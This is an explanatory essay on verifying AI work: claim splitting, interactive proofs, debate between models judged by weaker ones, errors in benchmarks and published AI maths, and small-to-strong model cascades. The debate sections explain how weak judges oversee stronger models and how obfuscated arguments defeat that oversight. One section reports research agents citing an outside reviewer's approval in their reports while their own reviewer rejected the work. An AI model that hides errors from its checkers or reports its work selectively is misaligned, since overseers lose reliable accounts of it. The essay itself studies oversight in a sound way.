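The trip to Paris shows what a checker can miss by looking only at the parts. The flight and the hotel are both valid bookings, and a checker that received them separately would approve both, because the error is in how they fit together. A report can have the same problem if part-time staff are counted as employees in one chapter but not in another. Each figure may be right by its own definition, but comparing them is meaningless.

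Omissions can get lost in the same way. Suppose the museum budget that left out tickets for the eight adults is broken into a list of claims about coaches, drivers and tickets for pupils. A checker could confirm every claim without noticing the missing tickets, because the list doesn't mention them. The list therefore also needs claims about the whole budget, such as "the budget covers all 102 people". Writing a complete list may take more capability than checking any item on it, so it can make sense for a stronger model to write the list and a small one to check it.

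For a proof, the list can include the links between the parts. Hao and colleagues build a graph from each official solution, showing which earlier claims each new claim depends on. A checker can then take one claim at a time, assume the claims it depends on, and check only whether the new one follows. If every link holds and the starting points are true, the conclusion is true. Few essays or business plans have links this strict, because their evidence usually makes a conclusion more likely without proving it.

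Splitting a report into claims also affects the recognition and detection rates for the whole report. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, and a checker accepts 98% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones, with independent errors. It accepts every claim in a fully correct report with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%, so it rejects about a third of correct reports. If exactly one claim is false, the report passes with probability 0.2 × 0.98^19, or about 14%. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that the report is fully correct, rather than wrong in one claim, by 4.9, the same factor as for approving a single claim.

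Splitting a report into small claims makes an approval more trustworthy only if the checker judges those claims better than it judges the whole report. Even if it doesn't, splitting makes a rejection more useful, because the reader can see which claim failed.

### Questioning a stronger model

No short proof is known for some claims, such as the claim that no setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Around 1990, the computer scientists Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how a limited checker can test such a claim by questioning a far more powerful prover, a method called an interactive proof. Like Freivalds' test for matrix products, it depends on random choices that the prover can't predict.

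Take the formula "(a or b) and not-a and not-b", which nothing satisfies. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it becomes

$$g(a,b)=(a+b-ab)(1-a)(1-b)$$

which equals 1 for a setting that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other setting. The claim that no setting works is then the claim that the four values of g add up to 0. The checker could add four numbers itself, but the following method also works when there are too many to add.

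1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of b, with a left open. The prover sends the expression a − a². The checker puts in a = 0 and a = 1 and confirms that the results add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random number for a, say 5. The prover's expression gives −20, so g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) should add up to −20. The checker asks for g(5, b) with b left open, and the prover sends −4(5 − 4b)(1 − b). This gives −20 for b = 0 and 0 for b = 1, as it should.
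3. The checker picks a random number for b, say 3. The prover's second expression gives −56. The checker now has a number for each variable, so it computes g(5, 3) from the formula itself, gets −56, and accepts.

If some setting satisfied the formula, the true sum would not be 0, and the prover's first expression would have to be wrong to pass the first test. Two different expressions whose highest power is a square agree on at most two numbers. If the checker picks from 100 numbers, the error has at most a 2% chance of disappearing at each of the two random choices, or at most 4% in total. If the error remains, the last comparison fails. For a formula with 100 variables, the checker runs about 100 such rounds, choosing from a much larger range of numbers, instead of trying 10^30 settings.

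The checker in this method needs only arithmetic, and its check does not reveal why the formula has no solution. But the method works because the claim that no solution exists translates exactly into algebra. Nobody has such a translation for the claim that a diet is healthy or that a legal argument is sound.

#### Debate

Debate is an attempt to get a similar benefit for claims in ordinary language. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). One strong model criticises the claims of another, and a weaker model judges. The judge doesn't need to examine everything, because the critic directs it to the part of the work that seems most likely to be wrong.

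In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

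*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the answer. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and must produce exactly the right grid of coloured cells. In consultancy, the producer defended its answer. In debate, a critic also examined the answer and said whether it agreed and why. The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1, and how often the judge did its own check when it reached a correct verdict.

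| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge's own checks, consultancy | Judge's own checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

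Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles itself, so its result shows that a judge can benefit from criticism of work it usually couldn't have done. The two Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini pairings that improved did so mostly by rejecting more wrong answers, while the improvement with Opus came mostly from accepting more correct ones.

One programming task was to construct a tree, a branching diagram that starts from a single root, with a given number of nodes n. Each node has a count, which includes the node itself and every node below it, and these counts must add up to a given total s. The producer's program reported a total as impossible only when s was less than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum and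 gave a failing case, the judge derived the minimum itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that no total below 5 is possible, and rejected the program.

In another task, a program gave the right results except when n was 0, where it printed 4, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0, although the code had no such rule, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. Running the program on that input would have shown the judge that it prints 4.

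According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's objection instead of summarising it. Neither condition was met in either of the unsuccessful pairings, so we can't tell from these experiments which matters more. Those pairings also had the least capable judges. Of the aids in this section, debate seems to demand the most from the checker, and the evidence for it comes from judges that are weaker than the producer but not especially small.

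The size of the gains also depends on what they are measured against. Part of the original gain for Qwen3.5-35B came from poor results in consultancy, and the gain shrank but remained significant when the judge had a simpler prompt. The original prompt had encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many more correct answers without making its approvals much more reliable.

In 94% to 99% of cases, a judge that read only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as one that read the full debate. A user can therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one critique, which also takes much less compute.

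A critic can raise a valid objection to one step even when the final answer is correct. In trials with recent Olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. A judge who rightly accepted an objection to such a step would then reject a correct answer. The researchers suggest grading such work against a list of specific requirements, so that each objection addresses a point that matters.

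#### When nobody can find the faulty step

Debate assumes that a critic who knows an answer is wrong can point to a small part of it that shows this. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano argued that this assumption may fail, a problem they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A critic can then correctly say that the argument probably contains an error but be unable to say where, and any step the judge examines will almost certainly look fine.

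In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate for tasks that a model can do by following a definite procedure. If the critic can run the same procedure, it can find the first step where the two records differ, and the judge then has to check only that step. This doesn't help when a model reaches its answer in a way that nobody can write out as a procedure.

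In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a version in which the critic gives a probability for each step instead of having to find the error. The producer then has to pick a step whose probability it disputes, and the next round is about that step. Their guarantee requires that small changes in these probabilities don't change the probability of the conclusion much. The 1,000-step argument fails this requirement, since raising each step from 99.9% to 100% raises the conclusion from 37% to 100%. The producer would have to find another argument for the same conclusion that meets the requirement, and there may not be one.

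A judge can also refuse to approve any argument that it can't check in manageable pieces, though it will then reject some correct work. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues don't show how often that would happen, because in their tasks a single failing input or wrong grid cell can show that an answer is incorrect.

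## How do errors come to light when no stronger checker is available?

John Wentworth, who argued that checking is not generally easier than doing, has also argued that users who can't check a piece of work can't solve the problem just by paying an expert to do it. A founder who can't program may be able to afford a software engineer, but can't tell a good one from a confident bad one, because choosing well takes some of the knowledge the founder lacks.

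Wentworth's historical example is smallpox, which killed Louis XV of France in 1774. That same year, an English farmer called Benjamin Jesty infected his wife and sons with cowpox, a much milder disease, to protect them from smallpox. If the king had offered a fortune for protection, Jesty would have been competing with many people selling useless remedies, and neither the king nor his doctors would have known whom to believe.

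One reader replied with a test that needs no expertise. A colour-blind person has two balls that look the same to him, and an expert says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the expert whether he swapped them. An expert who sees the colours is right every time, but one who is bluffing is right half the time, and so has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Like the interactive proof for formulas, the test shows that the expert can tell the balls apart but not how.

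Wentworth liked the example but pointed out that the checker has to be able to intervene with reasonable effort. Swapping two balls takes little effort. The king could have given cowpox to some villagers and counted how many of them, and how many of their neighbours, later caught smallpox. This would have required time and an understanding of fair comparisons, but no theory of immunity.

Checking a track record takes less work than running a new test, but it can mislead when there are many candidates. Suppose that only one of 1,000 people who claim to see the colours really does, and the rest guess. After ten trials, the real expert has a perfect record, and so, on average, does one of the guessers, so picking someone with a perfect record is little better than a coin toss. After twenty trials, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the expert. Even a long record may not carry over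 to harder questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's approval was a useful sign that an answer was correct on graduate-level science questions, but not on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Asking people who have done the same work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of choosing an expert. They had an AI agent attempt the research questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on those questions, to grade the attempts. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data a tabular model receives. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper.

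The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

AI reviewers had seen the drafts first. One was a copy of the model that received only the finished document and a conference's review form. It did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports.

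The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In the paper on data for tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal exists. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example". The agent's own reviewer had also objected that six failed statistics don't establish a general result. But it listed this among many minor complaints without making clear that the error was fatal, and the agent added caveats instead of changing its approach.

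This is not enough to show that the AI reviewers can judge research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejects everything would have done as well as the self-review. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. The study provides some evidence about the detection rate but none about the recognition rate.

Some errors came to light without a reviewer, because an experiment contradicted the claim. In the project on personas, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the agent's main finding. In the other project, a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the paper's conclusion until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

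The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can be inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues describe trials in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A specialist's verdict on open-ended work is therefore a much less stable standard than the answer to a sum.

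### Errors in the answer key

Two prominent benchmarks, which are supposed to provide that kind of stable standard, turned out to contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A human review followed, and in June Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%.

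A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Confirming an answer independently may take a vetter just as long, which is one plausible reason so many errors survived. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, or 42% in total. Epoch removed 7 of the 50 research-level problems but only 5 of the other 300, so errors in the hardest problems may also have been more difficult to fix.

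The correction shows that models can help find errors that specialists missed. Mathematicians reviewed the models' flags, so it's unclear from this case how well the models would have done alone.

Errors in an answer key also distort measurements of checkers. Suppose a third of the answers in a key are wrong, and a producer solves every problem correctly. A third of the producer's answers will then be counted as errors. A perfect checker accepts all of them, so its measured detection rate is 0.

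#### Tests that check the wrong thing

SWE-bench Pro is a set of coding tasks drawn automatically from the histories of software projects. A program tests whether the model's code adds the new feature without breaking the old ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for an older benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after the company audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken.

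A project's maintainers originally used each test to check a particular change. They had often discussed that change at length, and the model is given little of that discussion. Some tests therefore require details missing from the task. Others cover so little of the feature that incomplete code passes.

OpenAI began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then ran the flagged tasks' tests and inspected the projects' files, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classed 249 as broken.

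The largest difference was in tests that cover too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. That fits the earlier finding that checkers have more trouble with omissions than with other errors, since a missing test is an omission. The comparison doesn't fully separate people from models, though, because a person made the final decision in the agents' review and the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view.

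High scores should already have raised doubts. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have done so because the tests covered too little, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the original code from its training data.

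An outsider also audited the whole benchmark and, in a comment quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The outsider added that the maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem, and finding an error does little for other users if nobody corrects the benchmark.

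### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems. They were largely the work of a model it had not released, so outside mathematicians couldn't use that model to check them. OpenAI also supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had one (*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

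OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's claim that an internal audit found the sign error, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

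Either way, the error came to light after publication, and by then it had spread to other papers. People checking a paper often take the earlier results it builds on as given, so one false result can invalidate several papers whose own arguments are sound.

Specialists can read only a small part of such a release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in the proofs without a Lean version.

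Poor writing makes the work even harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. That is a reason to reject the paper as badly written, but nobody can tell from it whether the theorem is true.

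Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, about one of the best-known results, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". That verdict is weak evidence unless it comes with a specific false step that others can inspect, because checkers often reject correct answers to problems they can't solve.

The share of published results that are false also depends on how many attempts failed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Suppose the model solved 350 of them, and a convincing false proof passed the company's checks for 1% of the other 3,650. About 37 of the 387 results would then be false, or nearly one in ten. If the model had solved 350 out of only 1,000 problems, the same 1% rate would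 make less than 2% of the results false. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how selective the release was.

### Formal proofs that don't match the claim

A formally proved result can still mislead readers if it differs from what the paper or announcement claims. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with a written paper and a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that their arguments differ.

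For example, both proofs must bound an integral that involves an auxiliary function φ. The Lean version takes out a factor of φ² where the paper takes out φ⁴, and doesn't need a published result that the paper relies on there. So Lean's approval doesn't show whether the paper's version of this step is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

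The error here was assuming that the formal proof certified the written one. Lean couldn't reveal this because it checked only the formal proof. People found the mismatch by reading both texts side by side, which takes specialist knowledge and a lot of time.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The dispute that followed was over the statement proved, not the steps of the proof. A group of physicists later released the Lean code with an assessment. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes this form unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory.

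This is one critic's reading, and the critic doesn't dispute that the formal proof is valid. But it shows how a reader who understands the physics can challenge a claim by comparing the formal statement with the official problem, without following 1,147 pages.

### When nobody has found a fault

Most research claims have no formal proof or experiment that would settle them, but a checker can still try to refute them. *Theorist Toolbox* compares three ways of doing this kind of work on the problem of designing incentives against grade manipulation at universities. In the simplest, Claude Opus 4.8 writes one careful proof and checks it itself. In another, Claude makes claims and OpenAI's Codex tries to refute them, while a program runs numerical simulations. The most elaborate uses several agents and a reviewer that has to approve each result.

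The pair of models caught three of its own false claims, including one that a payment system would balance its budget. In the larger project, the reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading. The scheme scored each grader with a number unrelated to what that grader had observed, so it gave graders no reason to be honest. The single careful proof looked the most finished of the three results but had been checked the least.

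A person can inspect the reasons for these rejections. The claims that survived are less well supported, and *Theorist Toolbox* labels its mathematics as unverified. A failed refutation is stronger evidence for a claim when the same effort would refute more false claims. Suppose a checker never objects to a true claim. If it refutes 90% of false ones, a failed attempt multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 10. If it refutes only 10%, the factor is 1.11. *Theorist Toolbox* did not measure this rate for its checkers, and one worked example would not be enough to do so.

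Agreement between separate attempts has the same weakness. Two of the three methods produced the same unusual formula without access to each other's work, and *Theorist Toolbox* treats this as a reason to be more confident in the formula. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the mathematics both times, so it could have made the same mistake twice.

Unlike a failed search for errors, a certificate covers every case that the claim covers. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and the primes problem has only 36 pairs, so all of them can be tested. But after a thousand failed attacks on a security protocol, the next one could still succeed.

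#### The errors that nobody has counted

All of these cases share a bias, because people can count only the errors they eventually found. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of OpenAI's release, but that is only a minimum for the share that are wrong. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro looked only at the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so their count of 249 broken tasks leaves out any among the other 445.

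No one designed these cases to compare checkers, either. The later reviewers usually differed from the earlier ones in several ways, such as having more time, better tools or a specific reason to look for faults. In both benchmark corrections, people and models worked together. We therefore can't credit the later reviewers' success to a stronger model alone.

Two independent checks of the same work can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of manuscripts and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found. If the two work independently, the second probably finds about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are left. If both tend to miss the same kinds of error, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too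 low, so two copies of one model would be a poor choice of reviewers.

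## How should work be divided between small and strong models?

A company that handles thousands of support questions a day can pay for a strong model to answer them all, or it can use a small model wherever that is good enough. *Routing* means choosing a model for each task before any work starts. In *cascading*, the small model tries every task, a checker judges each result, and the strong model redoes only the tasks that fail.

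### Routing: choosing before the work

A router usually estimates from the text of a request how likely the small model is to succeed, and sends the request to the strong model if that chance looks too low. Suppose the strong model costs ρ times as much per request as the small one and receives a share φ of requests. Compared with always using the strong model, spending falls by a factor of

$$R=\frac{\rho}{\varphi\rho+(1-\varphi)}$$

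*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) applies this formula to a strong model that costs 25 times as much as the small one. Sending the strong model 5% of requests cuts spending by a factor of 11.4. The formula assumes that requests are about equally long, but hard ones often take more text to answer. If the strong model receives 2% of requests and each of those uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the saving drops from a factor of 16.9 to 1.5.

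RouteLLM, an early router of this kind from 2024, learned from people's preferences between answers by a strong and a weak model. Using GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B, it kept about 95% of GPT-4's score on MT-Bench and cut costs by a factor of about 3.7. On school arithmetic, it kept 87% of GPT-4's score and cut costs by a factor of only about 1.5.

A router has to predict which requests the small model will get wrong, and the model's average accuracy isn't enough for that. Suppose the small model is right 90% of the time, the strong one 99%, and the user wants 98%. A router that can't predict the small model's errors has to send 89% of requests to the strong model, which saves little. It does no better than *blind mixing*, which sends randomly chosen requests to the strong model. When Elbakoury and colleagues tested a trained router on 2,500 new questions, it got 96.28% right, against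 96.32% for blind mixing at the same cost.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026), a larger comparison covering 33 models and 21 datasets, is also discouraging. Most routing methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All were far behind a perfect router that always picks a model that answers correctly.

Part of that gap may be impossible for any router to close. A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) points out that whether a weaker model succeeds where the best model fails may depend on which responses the researchers happened to collect. A perfect router gets credit for these lucky answers, even though nobody could have predicted them from the question.

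Routers do worst on kinds of task they haven't seen. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two trained routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on three unfamiliar sets of tasks, while the largest model alone scored 64.5%. The paper's own router, which learns only from the results of the models it chose, scored 66.1%. In the newer tests in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar tasks when cost was ignored.

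Beating the best model is a hard standard for a router, which is meant to save money. The router that scored 44.6% on unfamiliar tasks averaged 56.5% across familiar and unfamiliar tasks, at about a quarter of the largest model's cost. Splitting requests blindly between the smallest and largest models would score about 41% for the same money. A router can therefore be worth having when requests resemble its training data, but there is little reason to trust it with new kinds of requests.

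### Cascading: checking after the work

A cascade has more information than a router because its checker sees an actual answer. FrugalGPT, which made the method well known in 2023, asked cheap models first, scored each answer with a small trained model, and passed the question on if the score was too low. Its developers reported savings of up to 98%, and on one benchmark of news headlines it matched GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that savings shrink when the small model often fails, because each failure means paying for a full answer from the strong model on top of the wasted attempt.

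Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade of 2026 models on the 1,319 school arithmetic questions in GSM8K's test set. GPT-6 Luna answered each question, and a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. If the rating was too low, GPT-6.1 Sol, the stronger model, took over. The cascade got 97.95% right and Sol alone got 97.88%, a difference of about one question, but Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much.

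Leaving out the price of the checks would have made the saving in this test look like a factor of 2.70. Sol was right on only 94.1% of the questions that reached it, because those were harder than average. The published figures imply that about a quarter of questions reached Sol, and that about 99.3% of the answers the checker accepted were right. Small models already do well at both producing and checking answers in school arithmetic, so other tasks may give much worse results.

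A cascade doesn't always need a separate check to decide when to escalate. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades that relied on signals produced along with the answer, such as the probability the small model gave to the words it wrote. The tests covered eight models, five benchmarks and nine kinds of signal. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

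Bouchard's simulations suggest that longer cascades add little because a low confidence score often means the question is hard for every model. The cascade then calls stronger models on questions they also get wrong. When he simulated scores that reflected only whether the current model had erred, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. A useful score would therefore identify wrong answers that a stronger model would correct.

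### One decision in full

Suppose a small model gets 80% of tasks right. Its checker accepts 90% of correct answers (the recognition rate) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (the detection rate). Each answer from the small model costs 1 unit, and checking it costs another. The strong model costs 10 units per task. It gets 95% of all tasks right, but only 85% of those where the checker rejected the small model's answer.

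Out of 1,000 tasks, the small model gets 800 right, and the checker accepts 720 of these. It also accepts 60 of the 200 wrong answers. The other 220 tasks go to the strong model, which gets 33 of them wrong. The cascade therefore makes 93 errors. The answers cost 1,000 units, the checks 1,000 and the escalations 2,200, which averages 4.2 units per task.

| Plan | Cost per task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
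| Small model alone | 1 | 20% |
| Cascade, detection rate 0.2 | 3.2 | 17.8% |
| Cascade, detection rate 0.7 | 4.2 | 9.3% |
| Strong model alone | 10 | 5% |

Compared with the strong model alone, the cascade saves 5,800 units on 1,000 tasks but makes 43 more errors, so it is worth using only if an error costs less than 5,800/43, or about 135 units. If a unit is one cent, that is $1.35. Sending a support question to the wrong department might cost less than that, but a wrong drug dose costs far more.

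Compared with the small model working without a checker, the cascade costs 3,200 units more on 1,000 tasks and prevents 107 errors, so it is worth using only if an error costs more than about 30 units. It is the best of the three plans when an error costs between about 30 and 135 units.

With a detection rate of 0.2, the checker accepts 160 of the 200 wrong answers. Fewer tasks go to the strong model, so the cost per task drops to 3.2 units, but errors rise to 17.8%. The checks and escalations cost 2,200 units and prevent 22 errors, so this cascade beats the small model alone only if an error costs more than 100 units. It beats the strong model alone only if an error costs less than about 53 units, so it is never the best plan. A user who compared only running costs would still choose it over the cascade with the better checker.

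The strong model's accuracy on the escalated tasks also affects the result. A planner who used its overall accuracy of 95% instead of its 85% accuracy on those tasks would predict 71 errors instead of 93 and put the break-even point at about 276 units, twice the true figure.

#### What a better checker is worth

The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested one cheap checker, GPT-4o mini, on answers from different producers. On school arithmetic, the checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, so its detection rate fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

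Rajput and colleagues then tried stronger checkers on hard competition problems, where the small model was wrong 39% of the time. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers but rejected 46% of all answers, and the researchers conclude that a good checker cancels the savings expected from the cascade. Their figures suggest, though, that the cascade was expensive mainly because the small model failed so often, since about 37 of every 46 rejected answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the correct answers.

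If the worked example uses those rates, 0.85 for recognition and 0.95 for detection, the cascade makes 5.65% errors, nearly as few as the strong model alone. If each check costs 5 units, the cascade costs 9.1 units per task, and there is little reason to prefer it to the strong model. If each check costs 2 units, the cascade costs 6.1 units per task and is the best plan when an error costs between about 50 and 600 units. Stronger checkers are therefore most useful when checking a task takes much less work than doing it, such as when a strong model reads a short result that took the small model hours to produce.

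### Spending a fixed budget

After an answer is rejected, the small model can try again, the user can run more checks, or a stronger model can take over. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) developed SPLIT, a method for choosing among such options with a fixed budget.

In its simplest case, one model writes N answers to a task, a checker accepts some of them, and the system picks one of those at random. Let a be the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The system gives a correct answer with probability

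$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the checker's precision, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows.

In the worked example, a is 0.72 and s is 0.78. If every task were equally hard, having the small model retry until the checker accepted an answer would use about 2.6 units per task and leave 7.7% errors, both lower than for the cascade. But if the small model always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer on every task the model can't solve. Errors stay at 20%, and the repeated attempts and checks raise the total to about 3.1 units per task. Real tasks fall between these cases. Llama-3-8B solved an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, it would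 have a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

SPLIT estimates this variation from a pilot, in which the models answer a sample of tasks with known answers many times and the checker judges the results. It also accounts for checkers that tend to miss the same errors. It then predicts how well each way of using the budget would work. Iyengar tested it on published data from seven benchmarks, using both real and simulated checkers. On tasks outside the pilot, its plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule he compared it with fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

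Some of those rules were easy to beat. "Always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small for the 70-billion-parameter model to produce even one answer. Three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model fit within the budget and reached 36%. Few people would follow the rule at such small budgets, but other results show real differences between tasks. Using nine judge verdicts instead of one improved results by up to 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It brought no improvement on MATH-500, where at least six of the eight available judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

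A check can also do harm when the agent can't try again after a rejection. For agents that repair software, checking a single attempt lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs. SPLIT used no check when the agent had one attempt, a lenient check when it had two, and a stricter check when it had four or more.

Iyengar advises remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the producer changes. On HumanEval's programming tasks, the same original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Even a checker that is a fixed program therefore misses a larger share of errors as the producer improves. For checkers that give a score instead of a verdict, setting a new threshold for each producer removed the effect. The pilot also has to use the models the user intends to deploy, since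 every forecasting method was badly wrong when it relied on small pilots with old systems.

### Letting the small model ask for help

In a third arrangement, the small model does the whole task but can consult a strong one along the way. Anthropic introduced it in *The advisor strategy* (2026), with its largest model line at the time, Opus, as the advisor and the smaller Sonnet or Haiku as the "executor". The advisor reads everything so far and sends back a plan or a correction, and the executor carries on. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* lists times to consult the advisor, such as before committing to an approach, when the same error keeps coming back, or before declaring the task complete, when the stronger model checks the smaller one's work.

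According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, pairing a weaker executor model with a stronger advisor suits long tasks in which most steps are mechanical but the plan matters, such as programming or research in several stages. It is less suited to single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and to work in which every step needs the stronger model. The benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

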